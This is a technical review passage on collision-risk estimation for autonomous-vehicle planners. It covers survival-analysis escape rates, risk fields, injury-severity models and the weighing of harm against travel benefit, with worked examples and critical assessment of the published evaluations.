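If the dangerous second begins after s₀ seconds, the chance that no escape has happened by then is exp(−0.5 × s₀). During the dangerous second the total event rate is 2.5 per second, so the chance that some event happens is 1 − exp(−2.5), or 0.92. Four fifths of these events are collisions, because 2/2.5 is 0.8. The accumulated collision probability is therefore

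P = exp(−0.5 × s₀) × 0.8 × 0.92

| Danger begins after | Chance of no escape before it | P with escape rate 0.5 | P without escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 1 s | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| 3 s | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| 5 s | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.86 |

In every row, the chance of a collision would be 86% if everyone kept to the predicted movements. The planner's figure drops from 0.45 to 0.16 only because the danger begins two seconds later.

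### Is the escape rate justified?

Eggert and Puphal defend this discount with the example of a collision predicted 10 seconds ahead. The prediction assumes that both cars keep their speed until then. Any braking, accelerating or steering in between, deliberate or not, would prevent that particular collision. In their traffic study, Puphal and colleagues define escapes as influences or behavioural options that help to avoid critical events. *Finding the Easy Way Through* (2025), which applies the same survival analysis to robots moving among people, interprets the escape probability more simply, as the chance of an unforeseen event in any time step.

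The discount also has practical advantages. A planner with a hard cut-off at 5 seconds would count a collision after 4.9 seconds in full and ignore one after 5.1. With Müller's escape rate of 0.25 per second, the weight falls smoothly to 29% after 5 seconds and 8% after 10, so cutting the plan off at 10 seconds loses little. Because the car keeps replanning, a distant danger regains weight as it gets closer. If nothing changes for two seconds, the 0.16 in the table rises to 0.45.

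Müller also had to prevent the planner from improving a plan's score by seeking out or avoiding escapes. His model therefore uses the same escape rate in every situation and assigns no cost to an escape. It assumes that after an escape, everyone stops immediately and nothing further happens.

That last assumption is hard to defend if an escape just means that something unexpected happened, because surprises cause accidents as well as prevent them. For example, a car that the planner expects to pass safely in front may brake. ROPT's growing ellipses allow for some of these cases, but the escape rate can only lower the risk. The ellipses also make a collision several seconds ahead count for less, so the escape rate discounts it a second time for much the same uncertainty.

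The escape rate can also reverse the ranking of two plans. Suppose one plan has a collision rate of 1 per second for one second, starting after 1 second, and another has twice that rate, also for one second, starting after 3 seconds. Without escapes, the chances of a collision are 63% and 86%. With an escape rate of 0.5 per second, they become 31% and 16%, so the planner would choose the more dangerous plan because its danger comes later.

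If an escape means that the driver or the planner will avoid the collision, a constant escape rate lowers the predicted risk for an avoidance manoeuvre that nobody has planned. The rate is the same whether the car has an empty lane beside it or is boxed in between a lorry and a crash barrier, and whether the road is dry or icy. The 2015 Foresighted Driver design was stricter because it planned an actual escape manoeuvre.

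For the car at the stop line, this matters most just after it pulls out. The car coming up behind poses the greatest danger several seconds into the plan, when the weight is already low. By then the ego vehicle is on the main road and can no longer wait for another gap. Replanning helps only while a safe alternative remains. ROPT also applies the survival function to the benefits of travelling, so harm and progress at the same future moment keep their relative weights. But progress in the next two seconds still gains weight relative to a collision five seconds away.

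The discount is therefore reasonable for dangers that the car can still avoid later, but risky for manoeuvres that it can't abandon once it starts them. It also means that P is not the probability of crashing if the car follows the plan. Engineers set the escape rate as a parameter.

### A comparison on German crash data

Eggert and Puphal tested survival analysis as a warning measure on 14 real crashes from the German In-Depth Accident Study, a database in which investigators reconstruct how the vehicles moved before impact. In seven crashes one car was following another, and the other seven happened at intersections. The reconstructions began on average 5.5 seconds before impact.

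They then altered each crash by hand to create a near miss and a harmless version, which made 42 cases in all. For the car-following crashes, they moved one car's path sideways so that the smallest distance between the cars was 7 metres in the near miss and 12 metres in the harmless version. In the near misses at intersections, the Foresighted Driver Model controlled one car, which braked and let the other pass. In the harmless versions, both cars drove at constant speed and crossed 2 seconds apart.

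At every moment, all three measures used the same constant-speed prediction of the distance between the cars. The survival method calculated an event rate that fell exponentially as this distance grew, and added it up as above. The Gaussian method took its highest overlap score over the predicted future, and the third measure was time-to-closest-encounter. Eggert and Puphal counted any rise above 0.7 as a crash warning, and counted the warning as a false alarm if there was no crash.

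| Measure | Mean warning before impact, following | Mean warning before impact, intersection | False alarms in 28 cases without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-closest-encounter | 0.47 s | 0.45 s | 13 |
| Gaussian maximum | 1.36 s | 0.85 s | 15 |
| Survival analysis | 1.46 s | 1.14 s | 3 |

A warning half a second before impact comes too late for most drivers to react. In the car-following crashes, survival analysis gave about a second more warning than time-to-closest-encounter and had the fewest false alarms. Changing the threshold for the other two measures would not change this ranking, because raising it would reduce their false alarms but delay their warnings further, and lowering it would do the opposite.

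The evidence for survival analysis is still thin. In crashes where one car was following another, it warned only 0.1 seconds earlier than the Gaussian maximum, while warning times within each method varied by about half a second or more. Most of the difference in false alarms comes from the seven near misses in which one car followed another. The other two measures raised false alarms in all seven, with average peaks of 0.78 and 0.84, while survival analysis raised none, with an average peak of 0.63. All seven were altered in the same way, so they are closer to one test repeated seven times than to seven independent tests. A small change in the parameters could have pushed survival analysis over the threshold in most of them. The distance of 7 metres, about two lane widths, is also large for a near miss.

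Eggert and Puphal chose the parameters by hand so that each measure would peak above 0.5 in a near miss. This tuning can affect which measure warns first. Ordinary time-to-collision, which they tested only on car-following crashes, warned 0.76 seconds before impact. That was earlier than time-to-closest-encounter, even though time-to-closest-encounter generalises it, and they explain that they had tuned time-to-collision for those crashes alone. The survival method also differed from the Gaussian maximum both in how it scored each moment and in how it combined the scores, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from survival analysis itself.

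### Removing futures that have already collided

The survival formula is exact if the event rates are correct. But ROPT calculates its collision rate by dividing the overlap score for one moment by the length of the time step, which brings back the double counting. The two cars side by side have a 10% chance of overlap at every moment for one second, and their true chance of collision is also 10%. With time steps of 0.1 seconds, ROPT gives them a collision rate of 1 per second, so the accumulated probability without escapes is 63%. It rises to 86% with steps of 0.05 seconds and falls to 39% with steps of 0.2 seconds. Engineers can compensate by fixing the time step and tuning the other parameters around it, but the total is still not a real accident probability.

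Weiss and Behl use a different conversion in *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes*. If P is the chance of overlap at one moment, they set the event rate to P/(1 − P) per second, whatever the time step. For the two cars side by side, this gives 10.5%, very close to the true value. But the formula has no natural unit of time, so the choice of seconds is a hidden parameter. If the same two cars stayed side by side for 6 seconds, the formula would give 49%.

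Weiss and Behl tested the method on 446 overtaking manoeuvres from a Formula One video game, each lasting up to 6 seconds. They took the true collision probability to be the share of 2,000 simulated movements of the other car that led to a collision. Their estimate was off by 6.5 percentage points on average. The best alternative, which summed the collision probabilities over time, was off by 13.5 points, the method that treated moments as independent by 45, and the maximum method by 48. The comparison with the maximum method doesn't isolate the effect of adding up risk over time, because that method also represented the cars as circles. When they replaced their own approximation of each momentary overlap with dense sampling, the error fell only to 5.8 points, so most of the remaining error probably came from how they added up risk over time.

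Müller and Eggert deal with the double counting directly in *Time-Course Sensitive Collision Probability Model for Risk Estimation*. Their model removes the futures that have already collided before it predicts the next step:

1. It represents the possible positions and speeds of the two cars as a bell curve.
2. It cuts off the part of the curve in which the cars overlap. The size of that part is the collision probability for this step.
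3. It fits a new bell curve to the rest, with the same mean and spread as the futures that survived.
4. It moves this new curve forward to the next time step and repeats the process.

In the example with the two cars side by side, the first step removes the 10% of futures in which they collide. There is almost nothing left for the later steps to remove, so the total stays near 10%.

In his thesis, Müller compared this approach with an event-rate model and with a Monte Carlo simulation of 10,000 possible futures. In one scene, the ego vehicle drove past a parked car and then a parked 20-metre lorry. In many of the futures where it drifts towards the lorry, it has already hit the parked car. The event-rate model did not exclude these futures, so it overestimated the chance of hitting the lorry, while the new approach stayed close to the simulation.

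The event-rate model made a more dangerous error when Müller varied the speed at which the ego vehicle approached a single parked car. When the sideways distance was small, the simulation gave a higher collision probability at higher speed, because a slow approach leaves more time to move away. The event-rate model gave a lower probability at higher speed, because the cars then overlap for fewer time steps. Müller warns that a planner using this model could speed up and hit a vehicle ahead instead of slowing down. His event-rate model differs from ROPT's in using the cars' actual rectangles, but ROPT also leaves the collided futures in its bell curves.

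Fitting a single bell curve can fail when the collided part lies in the middle. If two cars approach a crossing at the same time, the surviving futures form two groups, one where the ego vehicle goes first and one where the other car does. A single curve fitted to both groups is centred between them, where the cars collide, so it puts back some of the futures the model had removed. Müller's extended version splits the curve in two when this happens and also checks for collisions between time steps. It came closest to the simulation at the crossing, though it still overestimated the probability. Its estimates also jumped between scenes that only just needed a split and scenes that didn't quite need one.

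The added accuracy takes computing time. The model is faster than a Monte Carlo simulation with only 100 samples, but Müller says it is still too slow for real-time planning, because the optimiser has to evaluate many candidate plans in each cycle. He suggests using longer time steps where the road curves only gently.

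## Risk drawn as a map of the road

Integral risk gives a whole plan one number. Many planners instead give every place on the road a number of its own, and researchers call the resulting map a risk field. Zeng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *RiskWorld*, define it as a function

r_t: Ω → ℝ≥0

Here Ω is the area around the ego vehicle, seen from above, and t is the moment the map describes. The function returns a value of zero or more for each point (x, y) in Ω. A planner scores a trajectory by reading the field at the points along it. Engineers can build separate fields for cars, pedestrians and the road edge and add them up.

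The definition doesn't require the values to be probabilities, and usually they are only scores, though scores between 0 and 1 are easy to mistake for probabilities. The RiskWorld program takes a logarithm of its combined fields, rescales the result so that the scene's 5th percentile becomes 0 and its 95th becomes 1, and clips values outside that range. A value of 1 therefore marks roughly the riskiest 5% of a scene, even if the road is almost empty. Zeng and colleagues say that their fields are not calibrated collision probabilities.

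### Three maps with similar names

Most risk fields show the danger around other road users. The value peaks at each car or pedestrian and falls with distance, usually more slowly ahead of a moving road user than behind or beside it.

The Driver's Risk Field shows where the driver of the ego vehicle expects to be over the next few seconds. It contains no other road users, so to calculate risk, a program has to multiply it by a second map that shows what the vehicle could hit and how bad that would be.

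Honda's risk maps plot risk against future time and the ego vehicle's speed, rather than position on the road, so a velocity profile is a line across the map. In their lane-change warning system, Puphal and colleagues calculated the risks by probing. The program predicts one possible motion of the ego vehicle, with a fixed strength of braking or acceleration, evaluates its risk assuming other cars keep their speed, and then tries the next. They ran the system on a test car with a satellite receiver and several cameras, and it gave advice such as staying in lane and braking, or changing lane and accelerating. They note that potential fields, an older kind of danger map, often include uncertainty about where cars are but not how that uncertainty changes over the predicted time.

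### A place that will be empty

Suppose the ego vehicle is 40 metres from a crossing and travels at 10 metres per second, so it will arrive in 4 seconds. Another car is in the middle of the crossing, driving from left to right at the same speed. A risk field fixed at the present moment peaks in the crossing, so the planner brakes, even though the other car will be 40 metres down the side road by the time the ego vehicle arrives.

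If the other car starts 40 metres to the left instead, the error is more dangerous. The present map shows an empty crossing, but both cars will reach it after 4 seconds. For a bell curve with a peak of 1 and a standard deviation of 10 metres, the field in the crossing is 0.0003 now and 1 when the ego vehicle gets there. Replanning updates the map as the cars move, but by then the ego vehicle has less room to stop.

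One remedy is to calculate a separate field for each future moment and take the risk at each point of the trajectory from the field for the moment the vehicle will be there. ROPT needs no map, but it does the equivalent by comparing where two cars are predicted to be at the same moment. Another remedy, which takes less computation, is to stretch each car's peak along its predicted path, but this shows only where the car is going, not when it will be there.

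RiskWorld compares a forecast of the scene with a copy of the present scene and uses the difference to correct each trajectory's collision score. The correction can only raise the score, so it can account for a car that will arrive at the same time as the ego vehicle, but it can't lower the score for a crossing that will have emptied by then.

### The Driver's Risk Field

In *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020) looked for one principle to explain how people drive. Existing models each covered a single task, such as following a car or taking a bend. The researchers started from Näätänen and Summala's 1976 theory that drivers act only when the risk they perceive rises above a personal threshold, rather than keeping risk at a constant level. Under this theory, a driver is content with any position in the lane that feels safe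 enough and doesn't try to follow the centre line exactly.

In an earlier experiment, the Delft group asked people to steer around obstacles on a straight road at a fixed speed, and recorded their steering and how risky each situation felt. The field they derived was high near the car and decreased ahead and to the sides. In the 2020 model, this field changes with speed and steering.

It assumes that the driver holds the present speed v and steering angle δ. The car then follows an arc with radius L/tan δ, where L is the distance between its axles. For a point s metres along this arc and d metres to the side of it, the field is

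z = a(s) × exp(−d² / (2σ(s)²))

with height and width

a(s) = p × (s − v × t_la)²

σ(s) = (m + k × |δ|) × s + c

The height falls to zero at the distance the car covers in the look-ahead time t_la. The width starts at c, a quarter of the car's width, and grows with distance and steering angle. The constant k has different values for the inside and outside of the bend.

Kolekar and colleagues fitted these constants to one driver and got a look-ahead time of 3.5 seconds, p = 0.0064, m = 0.001, and k = 0 on the inside of a bend and 1.38 on the outside. On a straight road, the field hardly widens. In a bend with a radius of about 90 metres, where a typical car needs a steering angle of 0.03 radians, σ 30 metres ahead is 0.53 metres on the inside and 1.77 metres on the outside. Keeping the wide side of the field on the road pushes the car towards the inside, so the model cuts corners as people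 do.

The field's values are scores, although the researchers describe them as the driver's belief about the probability of being at each place. A probability density has to add up to 1 over the whole road, but this field adds up to about 120 at 10 metres per second and about 950 at 20.

#### From the field to a steering angle

The second map gives each place a cost. The driver's own lane costs 0, anything outside the lane boundaries 500, and another car 2,500. An overtaking lane costs 3.5, and an oncoming lane four times as much. The program multiplies field and cost at every grid point and adds up the products:

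C = Σ z(x, y) × cost(x, y)

The result C is the perceived risk. It is also a score, because the costs only have meaning relative to one another.

At 20 metres per second in a straight lane 3.5 metres wide, only the thin tails of the field extend past the lane's edges. If the sum counts each square metre once, C is about 360. In a lane 2.5 metres wide it is about 7,600, above the fitted threshold of 3,000 for normal driving. On a straight road the field's total grows roughly with the cube of speed, so slowing to about 15 metres per second in the narrower lane brings the risk back to the threshold.

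At each time step, the controller compares the risk with the threshold and the speed with the speed that the driver would like to reach:

- If both are too low to matter, the car accelerates towards the desired speed and follows the road.
- If the risk is above the threshold and the speed below the desired one, the controller looks for the steering angle with the least risk at the present speed. If steering alone can bring the risk under the threshold, the car keeps accelerating and steers only as far as it must. Otherwise it takes the least risky angle and slows down.
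- If the risk is acceptable but the car is too fast, it slows to the desired speed and follows the road.
- If both are too high, it takes the least risky angle and slows down.

The controller is designed to steer only as far as necessary. If it always minimised risk, as ROPT minimises its cost, it would constantly pull the car back to the middle of the lane.

#### Seven scenarios

The data used to fit the model came from a 25-year-old man who made ten runs in a driving simulator at his normal pace and ten after being told to drive faster. The "sport" version of the model uses the same field as the normal one, but its threshold is 5,200 instead of 3,000 and its desired speed is 26 metres per second instead of 21.6. It also responds more strongly to the difference between current and desired speed.

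Kolekar and colleagues then ran the model on a virtual track and compared it with published studies of human drivers.

| Scenario | Simulated variants | Behaviour of the model | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bends | Radius of 100 to 400 m | Cuts less and drives faster in wider bends | Same trends on real roads |
| Lane width | 2.5 to 4 m | Swerves more and drives faster in wider lanes | Same trends, in simulators |
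| Parked car in the lane | Takes up 0.9 or 1.4 m of a 3.5 m lane | Moves away and slows down | Same trends, in a simulator |
| Parked cars beside the lane | Row of 10 cars on one side or both | Moves away from a single row, slows for two | Same trends with water or grass beside the lane |
| Car following | Car ahead at 12.5 or 15 m/s | Keeps an almost constant time headway | Same trend, but shorter headways |
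| Overtaking | Slower car at 7.5 or 10 m/s | Needs more distance to pass the faster one | Same trend, but people return to their lane |
| Oncoming car | In the centre of its lane, or 0.3 m nearer | Moves away and slows down | They move away, but studies disagree on slowing |

The model reproduces an impressive range of behaviour for one with so few parameters. But the comparison covers only the direction of each effect, not its size, and the parameters come from one person. Some of the agreement is also less surprising than it looks. The field always reaches 3.5 seconds ahead and a car inside it has a high cost, so a nearly constant headway follows almost directly from the formula. Corner cutting follows from the two values of k.

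After overtaking, the model stayed partly in the other lane because the risk there was already below the threshold. The researchers also expect it to speed up at a junction, where the open road area is larger, which would be the wrong response for the car at the stop line. It also would not react to the car coming up behind after the turn, because its field extends only forwards. The researchers suggest adding artificial costs to junctions and traffic lights, and extending the field to all sides of the car.

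### MC-Risk

The same curved ridge can represent the danger from another vehicle if it starts at that vehicle. *MC-Risk* (Link, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way in a risk field with separate parts for vehicles, pedestrians and the road.

For each vehicle, a learned predictor proposes several paths and gives each a probability. MC-Risk places a ridge of risk along every path. The ridge's height falls to zero at the end of the path, as in the Delft model, and its width grows with distance, the path's average curvature and the vehicle's speed. MC-Risk then multiplies the ridge by the path's probability and by a "virtual mass", which represents severity and rises with the vehicle's real mass and speed. Because this mass is averaged over the whole path, a vehicle predicted to accelerate gets a larger virtual mass than its present speed alone would give it.

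Pedestrians and cyclists are harder to predict, so each gets a smooth hill:

H / ((d₁/ℓ)² + (d₂/w)² + 1)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the distances along and across the person's direction of movement, and H, ℓ and w set the hill's height, length and width. The hill gets larger with speed, and its centre moves forward, so a place just ahead of a walking person has a higher value than one just behind.

The road part adds a large fixed penalty outside the drivable area and low ridges along the centres of neighbouring lanes, with higher ridges for oncoming lanes. Only the weights of the predicted paths are probabilities. The total is a score rather than a probability, although Link and colleagues call the map calibrated.

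They tested how well it identifies dangerous road users, using only the scenes that end in a collision from RiskBench, a collection of 6,916 simulated scenes. The program labelled a road user risky if the highest field value at that road user was above a threshold. The main measure was the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the dangerous road users and raises few false alarms.

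| Method | F1 score, whole scene | F1 score, last second |
|---|---|---|
| MC-Risk | 68.6% | 90.8% |
| Everyone within a fixed distance | 65.7% | 82.0% |
| Motion prediction with a Kalman filter | 59.0% | 80.3% |
| MC-Risk without its pedestrian part | 61.4% | 71.2% |
| MC-Risk without its road part | 68.6% | 90.8% |

MC-Risk also did best on a measure that penalises mistakes more heavily as the danger gets closer. It scored 14.8, against 28.5 for the Kalman filter, where lower is better. The road part improved only this score, which rose to 19.7 without it.

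The lead over a plain distance rule is only three percentage points over the whole scene. Link and colleagues report the F1 score at whichever threshold works best on the test scenes, which inflates the score of any method with a tunable threshold. Because every scene ends in a collision, the test doesn't measure how often the field would raise an alarm in ordinary traffic.

For planning, they propose model predictive control, which replans repeatedly, like ROPT. The cost is the sum of the field's values at the ego vehicle's planned positions, the control effort, and the changes in control between steps. They leave to future work closed-loop tests, in which the planner drives the car and the scene develops from there. So there is evidence that the field can identify a dangerous road user, but not yet that planning with it makes driving safer.

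Another possible problem is that the sum grows with every time step the vehicle spends near a danger, so a planner could lower it by speeding past. Müller warned about the same kind of error.

### Cutting the field into free and forbidden areas

A weaving segment is a stretch of expressway where an on-ramp leads into an off-ramp a short distance later, so vehicles joining and leaving have to cross each other's paths. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial-temporal risk field-based coupled dynamic-static driving risk assessment and trajectory planning*, built a field for this setting that takes future movement into account. They modelled it on the field around an electric charge. The risk that another vehicle causes at a given place is

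E = m × exp(k × cos ψ × (β₁v + β₂a) + γ × v × T_r/a_max) / r

The risk increases with the vehicle's mass m, speed v and acceleration a, and with the reaction time T_r. It decreases with the maximum deceleration a_max that the brakes can produce. The risk also depends on ψ, the angle between the vehicle's direction of travel and the direction to the place, and is greater ahead of the vehicle than behind it. The other Greek letters and k are constants.

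The new element is r, which replaces ordinary distance. For each point on the vehicle's predicted path, the program calculates

√(T² + α × τ²)

where τ is the time until the vehicle reaches that point and T is the time it would need from there to the place in question. T treats sideways distance differently. At 15 metres per second, one metre to the side counts for as much as about 15 metres ahead. The smallest result along the path becomes r.

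For the car that starts 40 metres to the left of the crossing, the present position alone gives an r of about 3.8 seconds. Including the predicted path and the fitted α of 1.72 reduces r to 3.0 seconds, so the field at the crossing is about a quarter stronger. If the car is in the crossing now, r there is zero wherever the car goes next, so a single field would still show high risk at the crossing after the car has left. The planner solves this by recalculating the field for each future time step, using only the predicted positions from that step onwards.

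#### Calibration from drone video

Ma and colleagues filmed four weaving segments from drones, using two to fit the constants and two for checking. They assumed that drivers keep their risk within an acceptable range, and chose the constants so that the risk after a lane change or a sharp change of speed fell inside that range as often and as closely as possible. They set the upper limit at 4, the lowest field value among 30 scenes classed as dangerous by a time-to-collision threshold of 3 seconds.

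The number 4 is a score with no direct link to the chance of a crash. The risk exceeded 4 at some point in 14.9% of the nearly 8,000 three-second recordings from the other two segments. The method also assumes that drivers regulate their risk this way, so a good fit doesn't prove that they do.

Using the whole field as a cost would have taken too much computing time, and the solver could have got stuck on a poor plan. So the planner divides the road into half-metre squares at each time step and forbids every square with a risk above 4. It then looks for a quick and smooth lane change through the free squares, and smooths the path and the speed in parallel. It ignores differences in risk between free squares, so a square with a risk of 3.9 is as good as one with 0.1, whereas ROPT would prefer the lower risk.

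The researchers extracted 30 cases from the video and discuss four in detail. In these, the planner changed lanes in 31% less time on average than the human drivers, 44% less than a conventional planner, and 20% less than a planner trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. The average computing time was between 67 and 91 milliseconds, depending on the type of scene.

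The evidence on safety is weaker. In a crowded off-ramp case, the planner kept the risk below 4, while the reinforcement-learning planner stayed above 4 throughout. But the comparison measures risk with the same field that constrains the new planner and that the other planners did not use, so this result was almost inevitable. Counting collisions or measuring the smallest gaps would have been a fairer test. Ma and colleagues have not yet run the planner on a real vehicle.

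### Switching planners when the risk is high

A risk field can also be used to choose which planner drives. In *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026) let a neural network called TransFuser++ drive in normal conditions. It plans from camera and laser-scanner data and does well in familiar traffic, but can fail in situations that are rare in its training data. A second program checks each plan against a risk field. If the field's highest value along the plan exceeds 0.7, a model predictive controller takes over and uses the same field in its cost function.

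The field depends on traffic rules as well as positions. A database of facts and rules rates each road user as low, medium or high risk, and the program uses that rating to look up the height of the road user's bell curve in a table. The heights are 2, 3 and 4 for cars and 2, 4 and 7 for pedestrians. An emergency vehicle always gets the high rating. Intersections where the ego vehicle has to give way and lane markings it must not cross both get a height of 4. The program predicts where the other road users will be at each time step, so it avoids the error of the frozen map.

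These heights are scores that engineers set by hand, and several can add up at one place. So unlike the 0.7 in Eggert and Puphal's work, the threshold of 0.7 here doesn't mean a 70% chance of an accident. Janssen and colleagues found this threshold by experiment and list a more principled choice as future work.

They tested the system in 160 simulated runs in which another vehicle ran a red light. The runs combined four intersections, five speeds, four starting distances and two vehicles (a car and an ambulance).

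| System | Collisions with the other vehicle | Collisions with trees or fences |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ alone | 48 | 0 |
| TransFuser++ with switching | 5 | 7 |
| TransFuser v6, a newer network, alone | 8 | 0 |

The researchers emphasise the 89% drop in collisions with the other vehicle. Total collisions fell by 75%, from 48 to 12, and the newer network did better than that without any switching. All seven collisions with trees or fences happened in the same scenario, when the controller steered away from the other vehicle more sharply than the ego vehicle could follow.

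Janssen and colleagues tested only this one kind of emergency, so the results don't show how often the system would needlessly take over from the network in ordinary traffic. The system also ran slower than real time. It used data directly from the simulator on other vehicles' speeds and lanes and on which of them were emergency vehicles. A real car would have to work these out from its sensors.

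## Weighing harm against travel time and comfort

Most risk fields produce scores without a unit. ROPT measures risk in euros, so it can subtract the benefit of travelling from the harm that a plan may cause. Its complete cost function is

C = R − B

R is the integral risk: event rate times severity times survival function, summed over the predicted future. B is the benefit of the same plan:

B = ∫₀^∞ (b_t |v| − b_c |a| − b_j |j|) S ds

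Here v is the ego vehicle's speed, a its acceleration and j its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Passengers feel jerk as a jolt. The weights b_t, b_c and b_j convert all three into euros. The survival function S discounts the benefit in the same way as the risk. On a quiet road C is usually negative, because the benefit exceeds the risk.

The first term rewards the car in proportion to the distance it covers, because speed added up over time gives distance. Puphal and colleagues varied b_t between 0.10 and 10 euros per kilometre in their 2018 simulations. A value of 1 euro per kilometre equals 36 euros an hour at 10 metres per second and 108 euros an hour at 30 metres per second. Under this formula, an hour is therefore worth three times as much on a fast road as in town, even if the passengers are the same.

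Acceleration added up over time gives the total change in speed. Braking from 10 metres per second to a standstill therefore adds 10 × b_c to the cost function, whether the car brakes at 2 m/s² for 5 seconds or at 8 m/s² for 1.25 seconds. Only the jerk term penalises the hard stop more. Müller squares the acceleration instead, which makes the acceleration term four times as large for the hard stop as for the gentle one.

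The travel reward keeps growing with speed, so on an empty road the planner needs another term to limit speed. ROPT penalises profiles above a maximum speed, and the 2019 version also adds b_d |v − v_d| to the benefit, where v_d is the driver's desired speed. Puphal and colleagues print this term with a plus sign, so b_d has to be negative, or the benefit would grow as the car departed from the desired speed. It also has to be larger in magnitude than b_t, or driving faster than desired would still increase the benefit. Müller's planner treats the speed limit similarly, with a penalty for each metre per second above it that is twice the reward.

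### Impact speed or collision energy

The two versions of ROPT measure severity differently. In 2018 it was an S-shaped curve:

D = D_max / (1 + exp(−k (Δv − β)))

Δv is the relative speed of the two cars, D_max is the greatest possible damage, β is the speed at which damage reaches half of D_max, and k is the steepness of the curve. For an accident in a bend, the ego vehicle's own speed replaces Δv. Puphal and colleagues took the curve's shape from accident research on human injuries and assumed that damage to cars follows the same pattern. The formula in their paper lacks the minus sign, so with a positive k, damage would decrease as speed increases.

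The 2019 version uses collision energy:

D = D₀ + m₁m₂ / (2(m₁ + m₂)) × Δv²

The second term is the kinetic energy lost when two cars with masses m₁ and m₂ collide and stick together. D₀ is a fixed amount, so the formula gives a nonzero value for even the gentlest contact. For a bend, the energy is the ego vehicle's total kinetic energy, ½ m₁v². The result is in joules, so it must be multiplied by a price per joule before it can be included in a cost in euros.

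The table compares the two for a pair of 1,500-kilogram cars. It uses invented values of 15 m/s for β and 0.5 for k, and omits D₀.

| Relative speed (m/s) | S-curve, share of greatest damage | Collision energy (kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 9 |
| 10 | 7.6% | 38 |
| 15 | 50% | 84 |
| 20 | 92% | 150 |
| 30 | 99.9% | 338 |

If a crash at 30 metres per second has become unavoidable, braking to 20 cuts the collision energy by more than half but the S-curve damage by only 8%, so the S-curve does little to make the planner brake. At lower speeds the S-curve is more sensitive than the energy, rising more than sixfold between 10 and 15 metres per second while the energy roughly doubles.

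Collision energy also takes mass into account, but it is a poor measure of harm when the masses are unequal. A car hitting a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 10 metres per second releases under 4 kilojoules, about a tenth of the energy released by hitting another car at that speed. A planner that used this formula would therefore penalise hitting a pedestrian less than hitting a car.

### From impact to injury

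Müller objects to collision energy because it doesn't show who gets hurt. He uses conservation of momentum to calculate how much each vehicle's velocity changes in the crash, then converts that change into a chance of serious injury. "Serious" means level 3 or higher on a medical scale that ends at 6, an injury nobody survives. The chance reaches 50% at a change of 15 metres per second for a belted occupant and 8 metres per second for a pedestrian.

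Suppose two equal cars collide head-on with a closing speed of 20 metres per second and stick together. Each changes velocity by 10 metres per second, and each driver has a 7.6% chance of serious injury. If a lorry ten times as heavy replaces one of the cars, the remaining car changes velocity by 18.2 metres per second and the lorry by 1.8. The chance of serious injury rises to 83% for the car driver and falls to about 0.1% for the lorry driver, although the collision energy is only 1.8 times as high.

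Müller multiplies the chance of injury by a large weight and adds a fixed amount for things like repairs and paperwork. Like D₀ in ROPT, the fixed amount ensures that scratching another car still carries a penalty.

He then tested how the choice of severity model affects driving. He simulated an ego vehicle and one other vehicle, using a simple planner that picks one acceleration for the next time step and assumes constant speed afterwards. The constant model gives every crash the same cost. The wall model treats every crash as the ego vehicle hitting a wall, so the cost depends only on the ego vehicle's speed. The two-vehicle model uses the injury calculation above, and the multiple-crash model adds a possible second crash into a wall.

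| Severity model | Gap when following | When another car tailgates | When overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Large, same at all speeds | Accelerates | Stays behind or passes at full power |
| Wall | Grows with speed, then levels off | Brakes | Abrupt or gradual, depending on speed |
| Two-vehicle | Small, same at all speeds | Accelerates | Passes more slowly when space is tight |
| Multiple-crash | Grows steadily with speed | Accelerates | Passes more slowly when space is tight or traffic is fast |

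With the wall model, the planner brakes when another car is tailgating the ego vehicle, because the model assigns a lower cost to a crash when the ego vehicle is slow. In some cases this braking causes the collision, and the model does not account for what happens to the other driver.

Like ROPT, the two-vehicle model underrates collisions between cars travelling at nearly the same speed. Both of ROPT's collision formulas depend on relative speed, so they give a touch between two such cars a value barely above D₀. On a motorway at 30 metres per second, that touch can send a car into the barrier. Müller's multiple-crash model includes this danger, and its following distance grows with speed, as the two-second rule for drivers recommends, but less steeply. His results show the direction of each effect in simple scenes, which is enough to rule out the wall model but not to set a safe distance.

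### Two plans for one gap

In this example with invented numbers, the car at the stop line can pull out now or wait 5 seconds for a wider gap. Either way, it accelerates at 2 m/s² for 5 seconds and then holds 10 m/s. The planner plans 10 seconds ahead. If the car pulls out now, another car approaching from behind creates a collision rate of 0.00001 per second between the fourth and fifth seconds, and a crash would cause 10,000 euros of damage. Waiting carries no risk. The escape rate is 0.25 per second, each 1 m/s of speed change costs 0.2 cents, and jerk costs nothing.

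Without a discount, the car would cover 75 metres if it went now and 25 if it waited. Multiplying by the survival function reduces these distances to 19.5 and 3.3 metres, and the expected damage from 10 cents to 3.25.

| Cost in cents | Go now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 3.25 | 0 |
| Acceleration | 1.14 | 0.33 |
| Travel reward at 1 euro per km | −1.95 | −0.33 |
| **Total at 1 euro per km** | **2.44** | **0.00** |
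| Travel reward at 3 euros per km | −5.86 | −0.98 |
| **Total at 3 euros per km** | **−1.47** | **−0.65** |

At 1 euro per kilometre the car waits, and at 3 euros it goes. The two plans cost the same at 2.50 euros.

Both plans contain the same acceleration. It adds less to the cost of the waiting plan only because it comes later, when the survival function is lower. Without the escape rate, waiting would lose this advantage and the car would already go at 2 euros per kilometre.

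The simulations by Puphal and colleagues showed the same trend. With a higher travel reward, the car accepted smaller gaps and the car behind came closer, but always stayed more than 15 metres away. The traffic moved at a constant speed, as ROPT assumes, so the test didn't show how much of that margin would remain if the driver behind sped up.

### A minor accident that hides a grave one

The survival function assumes that no further events follow the first, so adding a minor accident early in a plan can lower its calculated risk. If a plan contains an accident with a probability of 0.5 and a damage of 100, its risk is 50. Suppose the plan also contains an earlier accident with a probability of 0.5 and a damage of 1. The earlier accident contributes 0.5. The later one counts only if the earlier one does not happen, so it contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 100, or 25. The total risk falls from 50 to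 25.5.

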